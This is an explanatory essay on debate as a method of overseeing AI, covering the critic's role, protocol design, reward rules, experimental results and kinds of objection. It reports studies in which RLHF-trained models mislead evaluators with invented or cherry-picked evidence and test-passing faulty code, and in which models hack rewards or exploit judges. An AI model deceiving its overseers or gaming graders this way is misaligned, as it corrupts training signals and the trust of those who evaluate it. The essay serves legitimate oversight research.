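# The Critic's Role in AI Debate: How Objections Expose Flawed Reasoning

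## How debate is used to oversee AI, and what the critic is for

Debate is a method of supervising AI systems in which two models argue over an answer in front of a judge, who may be a person or another model and is usually less capable than the debaters. One model, the proposer, gives the answer and defends it. The other, the critic, looks for faults in it and reports them. The judge reads the exchange and decides whether to accept the answer. The critic's reasons against accepting the answer are called objections, and the proposer's replies are called rebuttals. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method for questions on which people cannot tell a good answer from a bad one by inspecting it.

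### Why the judge needs help

Developers train language models partly on judgments of their answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare outputs, a reward model learns to imitate the ratings, and training then pushes the language model towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces the human rater with a language model whose verdict serves as the reward. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) consider it natural for a developer to use an older model to judge its successor, so the judge is weaker than the model it grades. With either method, a model can engage in reward hacking, which means raising its reward by exploiting the grader's mistakes instead of doing the task better.

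Ordinary training methods can teach a model to convince human evaluators without making it more accurate. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs, and gave people three minutes to assess each answer and ten for each program. After training, approval of the programs rose by 14.3 percentage points and approval of the answers by 6.0 or 9.4 points, depending on the reward model, while correctness hardly changed. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators accepted 41.0% of the answers before training and 65.1% after training with one of the reward models. The trained models invented or cherry-picked evidence, and wrote faulty programs that passed the simple tests evaluators tended to run. More time would presumably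 have helped these evaluators, but it would help less where the model knows things that the evaluator does not.

Irving and colleagues arrive at debate by asking what a person can still do as tasks get harder. A person can demonstrate the right behaviour for some tasks but only recognise it for others, such as a robot doing a backflip. On still harder tasks, an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to notice, so it makes sense to train a system to point flaws out. But a reported flaw may itself be a mistake, so somebody must be able to challenge the report, and that challenge may be wrong too. In debate, two opposed models carry out this chain of challenges, and the person judges only the point where it ends. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a plain-language account of the proposal, compares the judge to a jury listening to expert witnesses.

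### The debate game

In the 2018 debate game, two agents see the same question and each states an answer. The answers may be identical, since nobody assigns either agent a side. The agents then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, after which a human judge names the agent that gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so neither agent benefits from letting the other's bad arguments pass. Each agent criticises the other in this version, whereas later protocols split the work between a proposer and a critic.

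Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers "Alaska" and Bob answers "Bali". Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice then objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. The judge had not thought of this, and now leans towards Alaska. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one agent, on its turn, has nothing to add that would change the judge's mind, and concedes.

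The judge in this story might have felt sure after Bob's first statement and again after Alice's objection, but a fact was missing each time. A judge's confidence is therefore a poor signal of when to stop. The objection helped the judge without teaching them much about Bali, because it supplied one fact that they could understand at once and that bore directly on the decision.

Most of what one might say about the two destinations never comes up, such as the beaches or the weather in February. Each agent follows the line of argument that most damages the other's answer, and an agent that abandons its own answer halfway ("Hawaii!") should lose. The judge sees a single path through a large tree of possible arguments. That path is evidence about the rest of the tree only if both agents are strong, because then a better reply, had one existed, would probably have appeared. Irving and colleagues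 compare this to an amateur who watches two professionals play one game of Go and concludes that the winner is probably the better player. (With an idealised judge the comparison has an exact form in complexity theory.)

The critic needs to refute only one of the proposer's arguments to win, which gives it a good deal of leverage. In competitive debating, by contrast, a speaker loses points for leaving any of the opponent's arguments unanswered. The critic's rule suits arguments whose conclusion depends on every step. It works less well for a case that rests on many weak pieces of evidence, where refuting one piece settles little. For such cases, Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how much confidence each point deserves, so that a critic can attack a weak point only if the proposer has overstated it. They were not sure that human judges could apply this rule.

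Training uses self-play, in which a model learns by playing against a copy of itself, as AlphaZero did with Go and chess. Self-play keeps the opponents matched, because a much stronger debater might tell lies that its opponent cannot refute. Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, train one model as both proposer and critic while the judge, a smaller model, stays fixed. The judge votes eight times on each debate. If six votes go to the proposer, it receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25. There is no proof that such training converges. Irving and colleagues describe a cycle in which both agents become honest, lose the habit of pointing out lies because there are none, and so allow one of them to start lying again.

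### What the central claim requires

The method rests on Irving and colleagues' claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that holds, a model that learns only to win will learn to tell the truth, because false answers lose. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) argue in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that a debater facing a capable opponent cannot get away with claims the opponent can convincingly refute, and so should stop making them during training. Much of the critic's effect would then be to keep the proposer from giving wrong answers in the first place, which would not be visible in debate transcripts.

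The claim needs to be tested empirically, and it may hold for some kinds of questions but not others. The 2018 evidence came from a toy problem in which two programs saw an image of a handwritten digit, while the judge, an image classifier, saw only the pixels they revealed. One program argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and both had to name their digit in advance. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels and 88.9% of the time when it saw six pixels from a debate. With four pixels, its accuracy was 48.2% for random pixels and 85.2% for pixels from a debate.

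The lies that succeeded clustered on the digits 8 and 9, and Irving and colleagues suspect that the rules of the game were the cause. Debaters could reveal only pixels that were part of the pen stroke, so the honest player could not disprove a false 8 by revealing an empty spot where an 8 has ink.

To refute a lie, the critic has to find the flaw and be able to state it, and the judge has to recognise it as a flaw. In the holiday example, Alice must know about the late passport and mention it, and the judge must see that it rules out the trip. Losses at these three steps multiply. If the critic finds 90% of the flaws and can state 90% of those, and the judge recognises 90% of the flaws stated, the debate exposes about 73% of the flaws.

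The flaw is hardest to find in obfuscated arguments, which contain an error that neither debater can feasibly locate. A model may be able to tell that an answer is bad without being able to say why. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) studied this difference in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* by comparing two ways of picking the better of two answers from a model. The first used the model's own score for whether an answer contains a flaw. The second had the model write a criticism of each answer and human raters judge how serious it was. On summaries of texts, the score picked better, and larger models did not close the gap. On six-digit addition, with a program in place of the raters, written criticism did better. They suggest that one reason for a gap is that a model can guess from a summary's style that its author tends to make mistakes, without knowing of any particular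 mistake. These 2022 models had learned criticism by imitating people, so the size of the gap is out of date, but recognizing a bad answer is still different from being able to explain what is wrong with it.

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) points out that exposing a flaw is useless if the judge does not recognize it as one. Irving and colleagues had worried that people might hold on to a false statement they already believed, whatever the critic said. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested five pairs of a strong debater and a weaker AI judge on programming and logic puzzles, and a critic helped in three. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge also checked less once a critic had spoken. One of these judges, gpt-oss-20B, worked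 out 67–82% of its correct verdicts for itself without a critic, but only 16–31% with one. It repeated the critic's opinion as evidence instead of testing it. Both problems appeared in both pairs, so the experiment cannot show which one kept the critic from helping.

Debate also requires that attacking a true answer be harder than defending it, a counterpart to the central claim that gets less attention. Saunders and colleagues warned that a misleading criticism of a good answer may look just like a good criticism of a bad one. A critic trained to win can learn to exploit this resemblance, which is one form of judge hacking.

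### Training, single decisions and votes

Irving and colleagues treat debate as a way to train a model, which can then answer questions without debating. Other researchers study debate as an aid to a single decision, where a person reads the debate before deciding. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), for instance, people with mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 assessed factual claims about the disease. The two uses put different demands on the critic, because a misleading debate leads a reader to make one mistake, while training rewards the model for each mistake it causes and gives it many attempts to cause the same one again. The work of Elasky and colleagues falls between these uses. They measure how accurately a judge labels answers but don't train a model on the labels, and they caution that better labels do not guarantee a better model.

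Multi-agent debate is a separate line of work. As *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) describes it, several models answer a question, read one another's answers, revise their own over some rounds, and choose a final answer by majority vote, without a judge to weigh the arguments. *Debate or Vote* (2025) attributes most of multi-agent debate's benefit to the vote. Averaged over seven tests, a small Qwen model answering alone was right 72.1% of the time, and voting among several answers without discussion raised this to 76.9%. Results of this kind have little bearing on whether a critic helps a judge.

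Measuring what a critic adds requires a comparison without a critic. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy for this purpose, in which one model or person argues for an answer and no critic replies. Their consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time, a deliberately harsh version of RLHF. Human judges who could not read the story under discussion were right in 84% of debates between people and 74% of consultancies. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, judges' accuracy did not differ between debate and consultancy. Elasky and colleagues let their consultant argue for its own answer, because one that must defend an answer it would not have chosen may be an unfairly weak comparison.

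A second speaker might help the judge just by arguing for the other answer, even without refuting the first speaker. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) separates this effect from that of refutation with a "double consultancy", in which the judge reads a case for each answer but neither speaker sees the other's. Any advantage debate has over double consultancy comes from refutation.

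The newest results from human judges favour debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about unfamiliar technologies. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it, but did not improve after consultancy. Debate did correct some mistaken beliefs, though 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Results for AI judges were mixed. In one setting, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that was not statistically significant.

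### Why accepting a wrong answer costs more

A judge's false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers it accepts, and its false rejection rate is the share of right answers it rejects. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) defines the same two rates for programs that check answers automatically, and ties false acceptance more directly to reward hacking.

Elasky and colleagues consider false acceptance worse than false rejection because a model rewarded for a wrong answer learns that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while a false rejection only withholds reward from a good answer. In the three pairs in their experiment where debate worked, the critic's help reduced false acceptance by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, and false rejection stayed roughly level.

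Some arithmetic shows where the asymmetry comes from. Suppose a model answers correctly with probability *p*, and the judge has a false acceptance rate *a* and a false rejection rate *b*. If acceptance earns a reward of 1, the average reward is

*p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*a* = *a* + *p*(1 − *a* − *b*).

If the judge's errors are random, accepting wrong answers (with probability *a*) and rejecting right ones (with probability *b*) do equal harm. Both weaken the link between accuracy and reward, but the model still gains by being right as long as *a* + *b* is less than 1. Systematic errors are the bigger problem. If the judge accepts a particular kind of wrong answer with a probability above 1 − *b*, which is the rate at which it accepts right ones, the model earns the most reward by giving that kind of answer every time. If the judge habitually rejects a particular kind of right answer, the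 model only shifts towards other right answers, if there are any, and loses some variety.

Research on automatic checkers broadly fits this picture, although a checker is not a judge reading a debate. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes average reward rising while real performance declines, as accepted errors become more common. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a systematic false acceptance does damage only if the model can reach whatever triggers it. In one study it surveys, a model found such errors in its judge and training collapsed in five of ten runs; 88% of the falsely accepted outputs were empty. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) sets out two competing accounts of how large the danger is. In one, training tolerates checker noise of up to 20%, and any hacking was already present in the model before training. In the other, training amplifies even a trace of hacking. The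 formula suggests tolerance where the noise is random and amplification where it is not.

False rejection still matters because it lowers the chance of acceptance above which a wrong answer earns the most reward. That threshold is 1 − *b*, and *b* rises whenever a critic persuades the judge to reject a right answer.

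## How a protocol assigns the critic's task

How often a critic talks the judge out of a right answer depends partly on the task the debate protocol assigns it. The protocol sets which side the critic takes, whether it argues for its own answer or only attacks the proposer's, what it can read, when it speaks, and how it earns a reward. These rules vary widely, so two experiments on "debate" may involve critics with little in common.

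### Which side the critic takes

In the simplest arrangement, researchers assign each debater an answer to defend. Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, took questions with two possible answers and had one language model argue for each. Neither model could change sides between rounds, and each acted as the other's critic. The researchers also ran the debates a second time with the sides swapped, since AI judges tend to favour an answer because of its position on the page. After reading a debate, AI judges chose the right answer 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without help. The debaters had information that the judges lacked, so some of this gain may come from the evidence they passed on rather than from their criticism of each other.

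Assigned sides are convenient for an experiment, but a developer who uses debate in practice will want the model to give the answer it thinks best. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, therefore introduced open debate. One debater, the protagonist, argues for the answer the model prefers, and the other is assigned the opposite answer. They reused existing debates with assigned sides, and counted as the protagonist the debater whose side matched the answer the model gave when asked directly.

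The critic in open debate has to object even when the protagonist is right. On questions of knowledge and reasoning, the protagonist was right 84% of the time, so the critic was arguing for a wrong answer in most of these debates. The critic still helped judges notice when the protagonist was wrong, which they did far more often than in open consultancy, where a model defends its preferred answer unopposed. But judges also rejected right answers somewhat more often with a critic than without one.

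Elasky and colleagues removed the requirement that the critic disagree with the proposer. Their critic reads the proposer's answer, decides whether it agrees before the speeches begin, and keeps to that decision for the rest of the debate. The debaters can both win or both lose, and neither has to defend something it believes to be false. Elasky and colleagues describe this critic, which gives the judge a verdict as well as reasons, as closer to a verifier than an advocate.

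### What the critic reads, and when it speaks

Kenton and colleagues (2026) show their critic the question and the proposer's written solution, but not the proposer's private reasoning. The critic therefore attacks an argument written for others to read, which may omit doubts that appeared in that reasoning. In these experiments and those of Elasky and colleagues, the judge sees the same question and solution as the critic, so the critic has no hidden document to cite. It can only draw the judge's attention to something already in view, or work out a consequence that the judge has missed.

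In some protocols, the debaters don't see each other's arguments. In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023), two copies of a model each wrote a single argument for an assigned answer to a question about a text that the judge could not see. Earlier attempts at Anthropic had struggled because models failed to engage with their opponents, so these debaters had to guess the likely counterarguments and answer them in advance. Training the debater and judge together raised the judge's accuracy from 73.1% to 77.7%, while a judge that read no arguments stayed at about 67%. But this arrangement has the same structure as double consultancy, so the gain is little evidence of what happens when a critic finds fault with a particular argument.

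Where debaters do read each other, they can speak in turn or at the same time. Speaking in turn should favour the second speaker, who can answer the first speaker's final argument without getting a reply. Kenton and colleagues (2024) compared the two arrangements and found no significant difference in judges' accuracy. However, their debaters were prompted rather than trained to debate, and trained critics can exploit the last word. In the Elasky experiments, the proposer first gives its answer, and then both debaters make two rounds of simultaneous speeches. By the first of these speeches, the proposer knows whether the critic agrees with its answer, and why.

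The critic has the last word in the standard debate of Kenton and colleagues (2026), which ends after one criticism of at most 50, 100 or 150 words. A longer version adds a rebuttal from the proposer. Early experiments with the usual judge showed no advantage from the rebuttal. The researchers then weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its response to under 50 words. This judge's verdicts stayed accurate for longer in training when the proposer could give a rebuttal. A judge that can check the solution itself may have less need for a rebuttal.

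### How the critic earns its reward

Kenton and colleagues (2026) split the reward according to the judge's votes, so the critic receives 1 − *r* when the proposer receives *r*. Suppose that the proposer's answer is correct, and that the judge will accept it with probability 0.9 if the critic confirms it and 0.7 if the critic objects. The critic's expected reward is then 0.1 for confirming and 0.3 for objecting. As long as an objection has some chance of shifting a vote, it earns a higher expected reward than agreement, so the reward in effect assigns the critic to oppose the proposer even though nobody has explicitly given it a side.

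Radhakrishnan also set the two debaters directly against each other, but rewarded each with the judge's raw score for its own answer minus the raw score for the other answer, so a narrow win brought little reward. The research agenda behind that experiment also proposes letting a debate end undecided when neither side has made a complete and convincing case, so that the judge doesn't have to rule on arguments it cannot follow. It is not clear that this works in training. When Kenton and colleagues allowed draws in preliminary experiments, the results were similar to or worse than those of training without a critic.

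### Two instructions for the same critic

Kenton and colleagues (2026) wrote two versions of their critic's instructions, which differ mainly in what the critic should do when it finds nothing wrong.

In the "Honest Broker" version, the critic must put the truth first and helping a less expert judge second. If the proposer is wrong, the critic must find the single error that changes the final answer, explain it clearly, ignore minor faults, and then stop. If the proposer is right, the critic must confirm this, state that it has found no material flaws, and then stop.

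In the "Incentive-Aligned" version, the critic must give the strongest possible evidence against the solution. It also looks for a single error that would change the outcome. If it cannot find one, it tells the judge which part of the solution most needs attention. It must not suggest that the solution is correct, because "isolating the mistake is difficult, and you may have missed it."

In both versions, the critic's task is to find an error that changes the outcome, because the judge rules only on the final answer. A critic that exposes a gap in the reasoning should still lose if the answer is right.

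The Honest Broker version gives the critic one instruction for when the proposer is wrong and another for when it is correct, but the critic cannot be sure which applies. If it suspects an error but cannot find it, neither instruction fits, and it has to confirm an answer it distrusts or report an error it has not found. The Incentive-Aligned version avoids this problem by referring to what the critic thinks and has found, which the critic is in a better position to know.

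The judge can also infer different things under the two versions. An Honest Broker's confirmation is evidence for the answer, and its strength depends on how many errors the critic misses. Suppose that 30% of answers are wrong, and that the critic objects to 80% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. An objection then raises the probability that the answer is wrong from 30% to 77%, and a confirmation lowers it to 9%. If the critic objected to every answer, an objection alone would leave the probability at 30%, and the judge would have to examine its content to learn anything.

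An Incentive-Aligned critic never confirms an answer, but a judge who knows its instructions can still learn from a vague warning. The critic would have named a decisive error if it had found one, so a warning to look closely at step four suggests that it found none. The warning also shows a judge with little time where to look. A judge who does not know the instructions could easily mistake it for a claim that step four is wrong.

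These experiments warned the judge that the critic is "instructed to find flaws, even if the solution is correct." This is untrue of an Honest Broker, and it gives the judge a reason to discount sincere objections. Training made the warning more accurate, because the reward for winning overrode the instructions and critics given either version of them came to concede rarely. Only one of the four training runs that the researchers pooled used the Incentive-Aligned wording, so the comparison between the two versions rests on little evidence. Still, the result fits the reward rule, under which a critic that confirms right answers as promised gets less reward than one that doesn't.

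### Whether the critic should only attack

Neither version asks the critic to offer an answer. *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, OpenAI, 2019) suggests that this can put an honest critic at a disadvantage. People debated short physics problems in front of a non-expert judge, with one debater honestly defending the right answer and the other defending a wrong one. The dishonest debater often broke the problem down in a misleading way, then made claims that were individually true but led to the wrong answer within that framework. Debates seemed to go worse when the honest debater could only attack this case than when the honest debater made the constructive argument and the dishonest one had to attack. This impression came from practice debates, and the effect was not measured.

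One of their questions shows how such a case might run. The judge must decide whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The level stays the same, but a dishonest debater could argue that it falls because part of the bubble lies below the waterline, the air escapes when the ice melts, and escaped air no longer displaces any water. These three claims are true, and they make a fall sound inevitable. A critic who checks each claim will find none that is false, and objecting that the conclusion does not follow may sound like a quibble. The critic would do better to start from a different principle, that a floating object displaces its own weight of water, and point out that melting does not change the weight of the ice.

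Barnes and colleagues responded with rules that treat both debaters alike. The debaters move at the same time, and each makes a constructive argument and can attack the other's. The researchers also wanted to remove any advantage from speaking first or last, and to address a familiar concern in competitive policy debate that attacking and defending may not be equally easy.

Barnes and colleagues also specify how the judge should interpret silence. A debater can concede an objection or challenge it. If the debaters concede every objection while they still have room to argue, the judge should assume that those objections would probably have held up. The judge should also assume that no obvious objection to the remaining claims would have succeeded, since a debater would have raised it. The judge is told to suppose that at least one debater is honest, and to accept whatever both agree on. These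 inferences are sound only if each debater is able to object and has an incentive to do so.

The drawback of making the critic build a case is that it must then know the right answer, not merely that the proposer's is wrong. A critic can show that a computer program is faulty by giving one input that makes it fail, even if the critic couldn't write a better program. Elasky and colleagues therefore have their critic evaluate the proposer's answer without producing a competing one. A second case also doesn't necessarily help the judge. When Kenton and colleagues (2026) trained a model by showing the judge two solutions and asking for the better one, the model learned to exploit the judge faster than when the judge saw a single solution. Neither solution contained any criticism of the other, so this did not test the symmetric rules.

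An attack-only critic therefore seems best suited to mathematics and programming, where a wrong answer usually contains a faulty step or fails in some case. It is less suited to questions where someone can mislead by choosing what to mention.

### Whether a critic that may agree is still a critic

One reader of the study by Elasky and colleagues objected to its free stance. In the study's protocol, the critic reasons its way to a verdict, and both debaters can see that reasoning for the rest of the debate. The reader thought this sounded more like a grader with some extra scaffolding than an adversarial debate. In the reader's view, research on overseeing strong models needs to test the adversarial setting, in which the two sides really oppose each other.

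The authors agreed that their debate was not adversarial and called it collaborative. They defended this choice as part of a setting where the proposer argues for its own answer. They also hoped to train models under both arrangements, and suggested a reward rule for the collaborative one. If the proposer and critic disagree, one gains and the other loses. If they agree, both lose if they are wrong, and otherwise neither receives anything.

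This rule would change the critic's incentives considerably. Suppose a disagreement is worth 1 to the winner and −1 to the loser. When the answer is right, the critic gains by objecting only if it has a better than even chance of persuading the judge. Under the 1 − *r* rule, any chance is enough. The difficulty is in applying the penalty for agreeing on a wrong answer. In an experiment with known answers, the researchers can see when both models are wrong. In real use, only the judge could find this out, and the critic would have given it no reason to look.

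Kenton and colleagues (2026) came close to training a critic of this kind in an experiment. Using known answers, they rewarded a critic for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, whether that meant supporting or opposing the proposer. The critic improved only slowly. When they rewarded it for giving the correct verdict itself, it learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well. They suspect that progress was slow under the first reward because the judge's verdicts were too inconsistent to learn from or too rarely changed in response to the critic.

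Both sides of the dispute have a point, because they want the critic for different purposes. When the goal is to label answers, a more accurate second opinion can help the judge, and forcing the critic to oppose answers it believes gains little. Training is riskier because the proposer and critic are often the same model and may make the same mistake for the same reason. If the critic sincerely agrees with a mistake, the judge has nothing to examine, but a critic that has to object will at least present its best objection.

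### Working towards agreement

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) goes further and allows both models to change their positions during the exchange. Its protocol, Disagreement Resolution, borrows from human mediators, who help the parties reach agreement and do not rule between them.

Two models first answer a question independently, and the experiment keeps only the questions on which they disagree and one is right. On each turn, both models read the other's last argument and look for the crux, which is the premise, inference or subquestion at the root of the disagreement. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's, and writes a new argument. The exchange ends when they agree or after five turns, and the judge then gives its answer. In the comparison debate, both models must defend their original answers throughout.

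Jiang and colleagues tested two pairs of models, GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4 and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking, on 620 disagreements over expert-level multiple-choice questions. The judges were two much weaker models. On average, they were right 62.1% of the time after Disagreement Resolution, 57.0% after double consultancy, 49.2% after debate and 19.6% without help. Disagreement Resolution beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of debaters, judge and question set, and eight of those differences were statistically significant. Its average lead over debate was 21.3 percentage points with GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2. With GPT-4o and Claude, the lead was 4.3 points, and double consultancy did better than either protocol.

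Two other comparisons make the result less impressive. A judge that chose between the two models' answers at random would have been right half the time, so debate did no better than chance in this experiment. A judge that always trusted the more accurate model in each pair would have scored 64.6%, slightly more than the actual judge scored with Disagreement Resolution.

The judge had little influence on the outcome. The models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and one of the judges, GPT-4o-mini, then adopted the agreed answer at least 99.5% of the time. According to the analysis by Jiang and colleagues, the judge's accuracy is roughly

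P(both models end up right) + P(they still disagree) × *q*,

where *q* is the probability that the judge picks the right answer when the models still disagree. If they nearly always agree, the second term almost disappears, and what matters is which model gives way. Often it was the one that had been right. Jiang and colleagues call agreement on a wrong answer an "agreement trap", and such traps must account for most of the judges' errors. GPT-4o switched answers in 86% of its moves, going from wrong to right in 50% and from right to wrong in 36%. A model that gives way so easily is not much use as a critic.

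Disagreement Resolution's advantage over debate also depended on the judge being weak. With GPT-4o and Claude as the debaters, the weakest judges did 6.3 points better on average with Disagreement Resolution, but stronger judges did about 3 points better with debate. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a stronger judge can follow a complex debate and learn from the conflict itself.

They did not use the protocol to train models, and they assumed that models follow instructions and reason reliably. They consider both protocols similarly vulnerable to a dishonest model, but Disagreement Resolution seems more vulnerable. In a debate with fixed sides, an honest critic cannot concede, so the judge always hears the case against a false answer. In Disagreement Resolution, a dishonest model only needs to persuade its honest partner, and the judge will then almost certainly agree.

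## Kinds of objection and what each one proves

A critic can deny something the proposer stated, accept every statement but deny that the conclusion follows, or ignore the argument and give a separate reason to think the conclusion false. These objections prove different things, and a judge who confuses them may reject a right answer because the proposer defended it badly.

### Five objections to one argument

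Suppose a proposer claims that a function returns the largest number in any non-empty list. It gives two premises. The function starts with a variable called best, set to 0, and it replaces best whenever it meets a larger element. A critic could respond in any of these ways:

| Kind | Objection |
|---|---|
| Premise | "The function doesn't set best to 0. It sets best to the first number in the list." |
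| Inference | "Starting at 0 and only moving up finds the largest number only if some number in the list is at least 0." |
| Conclusion | "For the list [−3, −1] the function returns 0, but the largest number is −1." |
| Trivial | "For an empty list the function returns 0, although an empty list has no largest number." |
| False | "The function fails on [5, 5], because the second 5 never replaces the first." |

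A function that fits the proposer's description returns 0 or the largest number in the list, whichever is larger. It is correct unless every number in the list is negative. The inference and conclusion objections both expose this fault. The premise objection would be true only if the proposer had misread the code. The trivial objection is true but irrelevant, because the claim covers only non-empty lists. The false objection is right that the second 5 does not replace the first, but the function still correctly returns 5.

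### Premises, inferences and conclusions

The classification by target comes from the study of defeasible reasoning, reasoning whose conclusions new information can overturn. *Justification and Defeat* (Pollock, 1994) separates conclusive reasons, which logically entail their conclusions, from prima facie reasons, which only create a presumption in favour of them. A defeater is a consideration that overturns a prima facie reason. If P is a prima facie reason for Q, a rebutting defeater is a reason to deny Q. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the connection between them, that P would be true only if Q were.

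In Pollock's example, an object looks red, which is a reason to believe that it is red. Someone then learns that red lights are shining on the object, and that red lights can make things look red when they are not. This removes the reason to think the object is red without giving any reason to think it is some other colour. According to Pollock, all work on defeasible reasoning had recognised rebutting defeaters, but some of it had overlooked undercutting ones. He argued that these two kinds cover every way one piece of reasoning can defeat another.

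ASPIC+, a framework for modelling arguments, also covers attacks on premises. Modgil and Prakken (2014), in *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation*, introduce it with an example. A speaker argues that John was in London because he was in Holland Park that morning, and Holland Park is in London. But Jan reports meeting John in Amsterdam at about the same time, which attacks the premise that John was in the park. The speaker replies that she saw John in the park while jogging, so the premise becomes the conclusion of a further argument, and Jan's report now attacks it as a conclusion. It then turns out that John is a suspect in a robbery in the park and that Jan is his friend. This attacks the inference from Jan's report to the conclusion that John was in Amsterdam.

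Modgil and Prakken call an attack on a premise undermining, an attack on an inference undercutting, and an attack on a conclusion rebutting. (Here the critic does the rebutting, which is different from the proposer's rebuttal.) Their story also shows that the same fact can be an objection to a premise at one point in a debate and to a conclusion at another, depending on how much of the argument the proposer has stated.

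ASPIC+ allows attacks on an inference only if it is defeasible. In a strict, or deductive, inference, the premises guarantee the conclusion, so if the conclusion is false, at least one premise must be false. In a debate, however, a proposer can present an inference as deductive when it is not, as in the argument about the function. The critic uses the inference objection to point this out.

The proposer could fill the gap by adding the premise that every non-empty list contains a number of at least 0. The conclusion would then follow, but the added premise is false, so the critic's objection would become a premise objection. Modgil and Prakken consider treating all attacks on inferences as attacks on premises in this way. They note an argument that this leads to counterintuitive results, and they see merit in modelling how people jump to conclusions and revise them. In a debate, making the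 proposer state the missing premise at least gives the critic and the judge a specific claim to examine.

### What each kind proves

A successful premise objection removes the premise's support for the conclusion, but the conclusion may still be true. If the function sets best to the first number in the list, the proposer's first premise is false, but the function works and the conclusion is true. If instead the second premise is false because the function replaces best whenever it meets a smaller element, the function returns 0 for [2, 7] and the conclusion is false.

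An inference objection also leaves open whether the conclusion is true. It shows that the stated premises do not establish the answer, but the proposer may be able to supply what is missing. If the claim had been about a program that stores people's ages, the proposer could complete the argument by adding that no age is below 0. The answer would have been right all along, even though the critic had found a real gap in the reasoning for it.

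A successful conclusion objection shows that the answer is wrong, but not why. The proposer's argument has two premises and an inference from them to the conclusion. If all three were sound, the conclusion would be true, so the list [−3, −1] proves that at least one of them is faulty. Reading this short function confirms both premises, so the fault must be in the inference. In a program of several thousand lines, finding the fault may take a long search even with a failing input. A proposer could even change the function to return −1 for this one list, which would answer the objection without fixing the fault.

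One failing list is decisive here because the claim covers every non-empty list. A conclusion objection is weaker when both sides have only defeasible evidence. In one of Pollock's examples, two equally reliable friends disagree about whether it is raining. Each friend's statement is a reason to reject the other's, and Pollock advises believing neither. In ASPIC+, an attack on a conclusion or a premise succeeds only if the attacking argument is not weaker than what it attacks, but an undercutting attack succeeds regardless of relative strength.

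Someone therefore has to decide which argument is stronger. Modgil and Prakken describe two methods, comparing only the arguments' last defeasible steps or comparing their weakest parts. Suppose a man was born in Scotland, so he is presumably Scottish and therefore presumably likes whisky. He also loves fitness, so he presumably does not like it. If the inference from his birthplace to his being Scottish is doubtful, comparing the last steps ignores that doubt and may favour the conclusion that he likes whisky. Comparing the weakest parts takes the doubt into account, which seems better for a question of fact. Modgil and Prakken report that many people prefer to compare the last steps when legal rules conflict.

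### Right answers with bad arguments

These differences matter because the judge usually rules only on the answer. How far an inference objection should move the judge then depends on how often right answers come with faulty arguments. Suppose that 30% of answers are wrong, and that a serious gap in the reasoning appears in 90% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones. When the critic proves such a gap, the probability that the answer is wrong rises from 30% to

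0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 66%.

A judge that rejected every answer with a proven gap would reject a fifth of the right answers. If only 2% of right answers had such a gap, the probability that an answer with a gap is wrong would rise to 95%, and the objection would be nearly as good as a counterexample. The value of an inference objection therefore depends on how carefully the proposer argues, and it should grow as proposers learn to argue more carefully.

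A protocol could instead ask the judge to rule on the reasoning. An inference objection would then be decisive, and the proposer would have a reason to give sound arguments. But rejection would no longer mean that the answer was wrong, and proposers with correct answers that are hard to justify would lose reward.

Critics cannot always avoid the problem by attacking the conclusion, because that requires a failing case, a contrary source or some other independent evidence, and on many questions they have none. They can still expose a bad argument, but the judge should not treat a bad argument as proof that the answer is wrong.

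### Meaning, omissions and the breakdown of the problem

Some objections, such as those about meaning, are easier to recognise by what is wrong than by which part of the argument they attack. "Largest" normally means furthest up the number line, but a reader could take it to mean largest in absolute value. For the list [−9, 4], the function returns 4, which is right on the first reading and wrong on the second. The objection that "largest" is ambiguous proves only that the claim has two readings and that the argument may support just one of them. The proposer can answer by choosing a reading. If a word changes meaning between the premises and the conclusion, the fault is called equivocation, and the inference fails.

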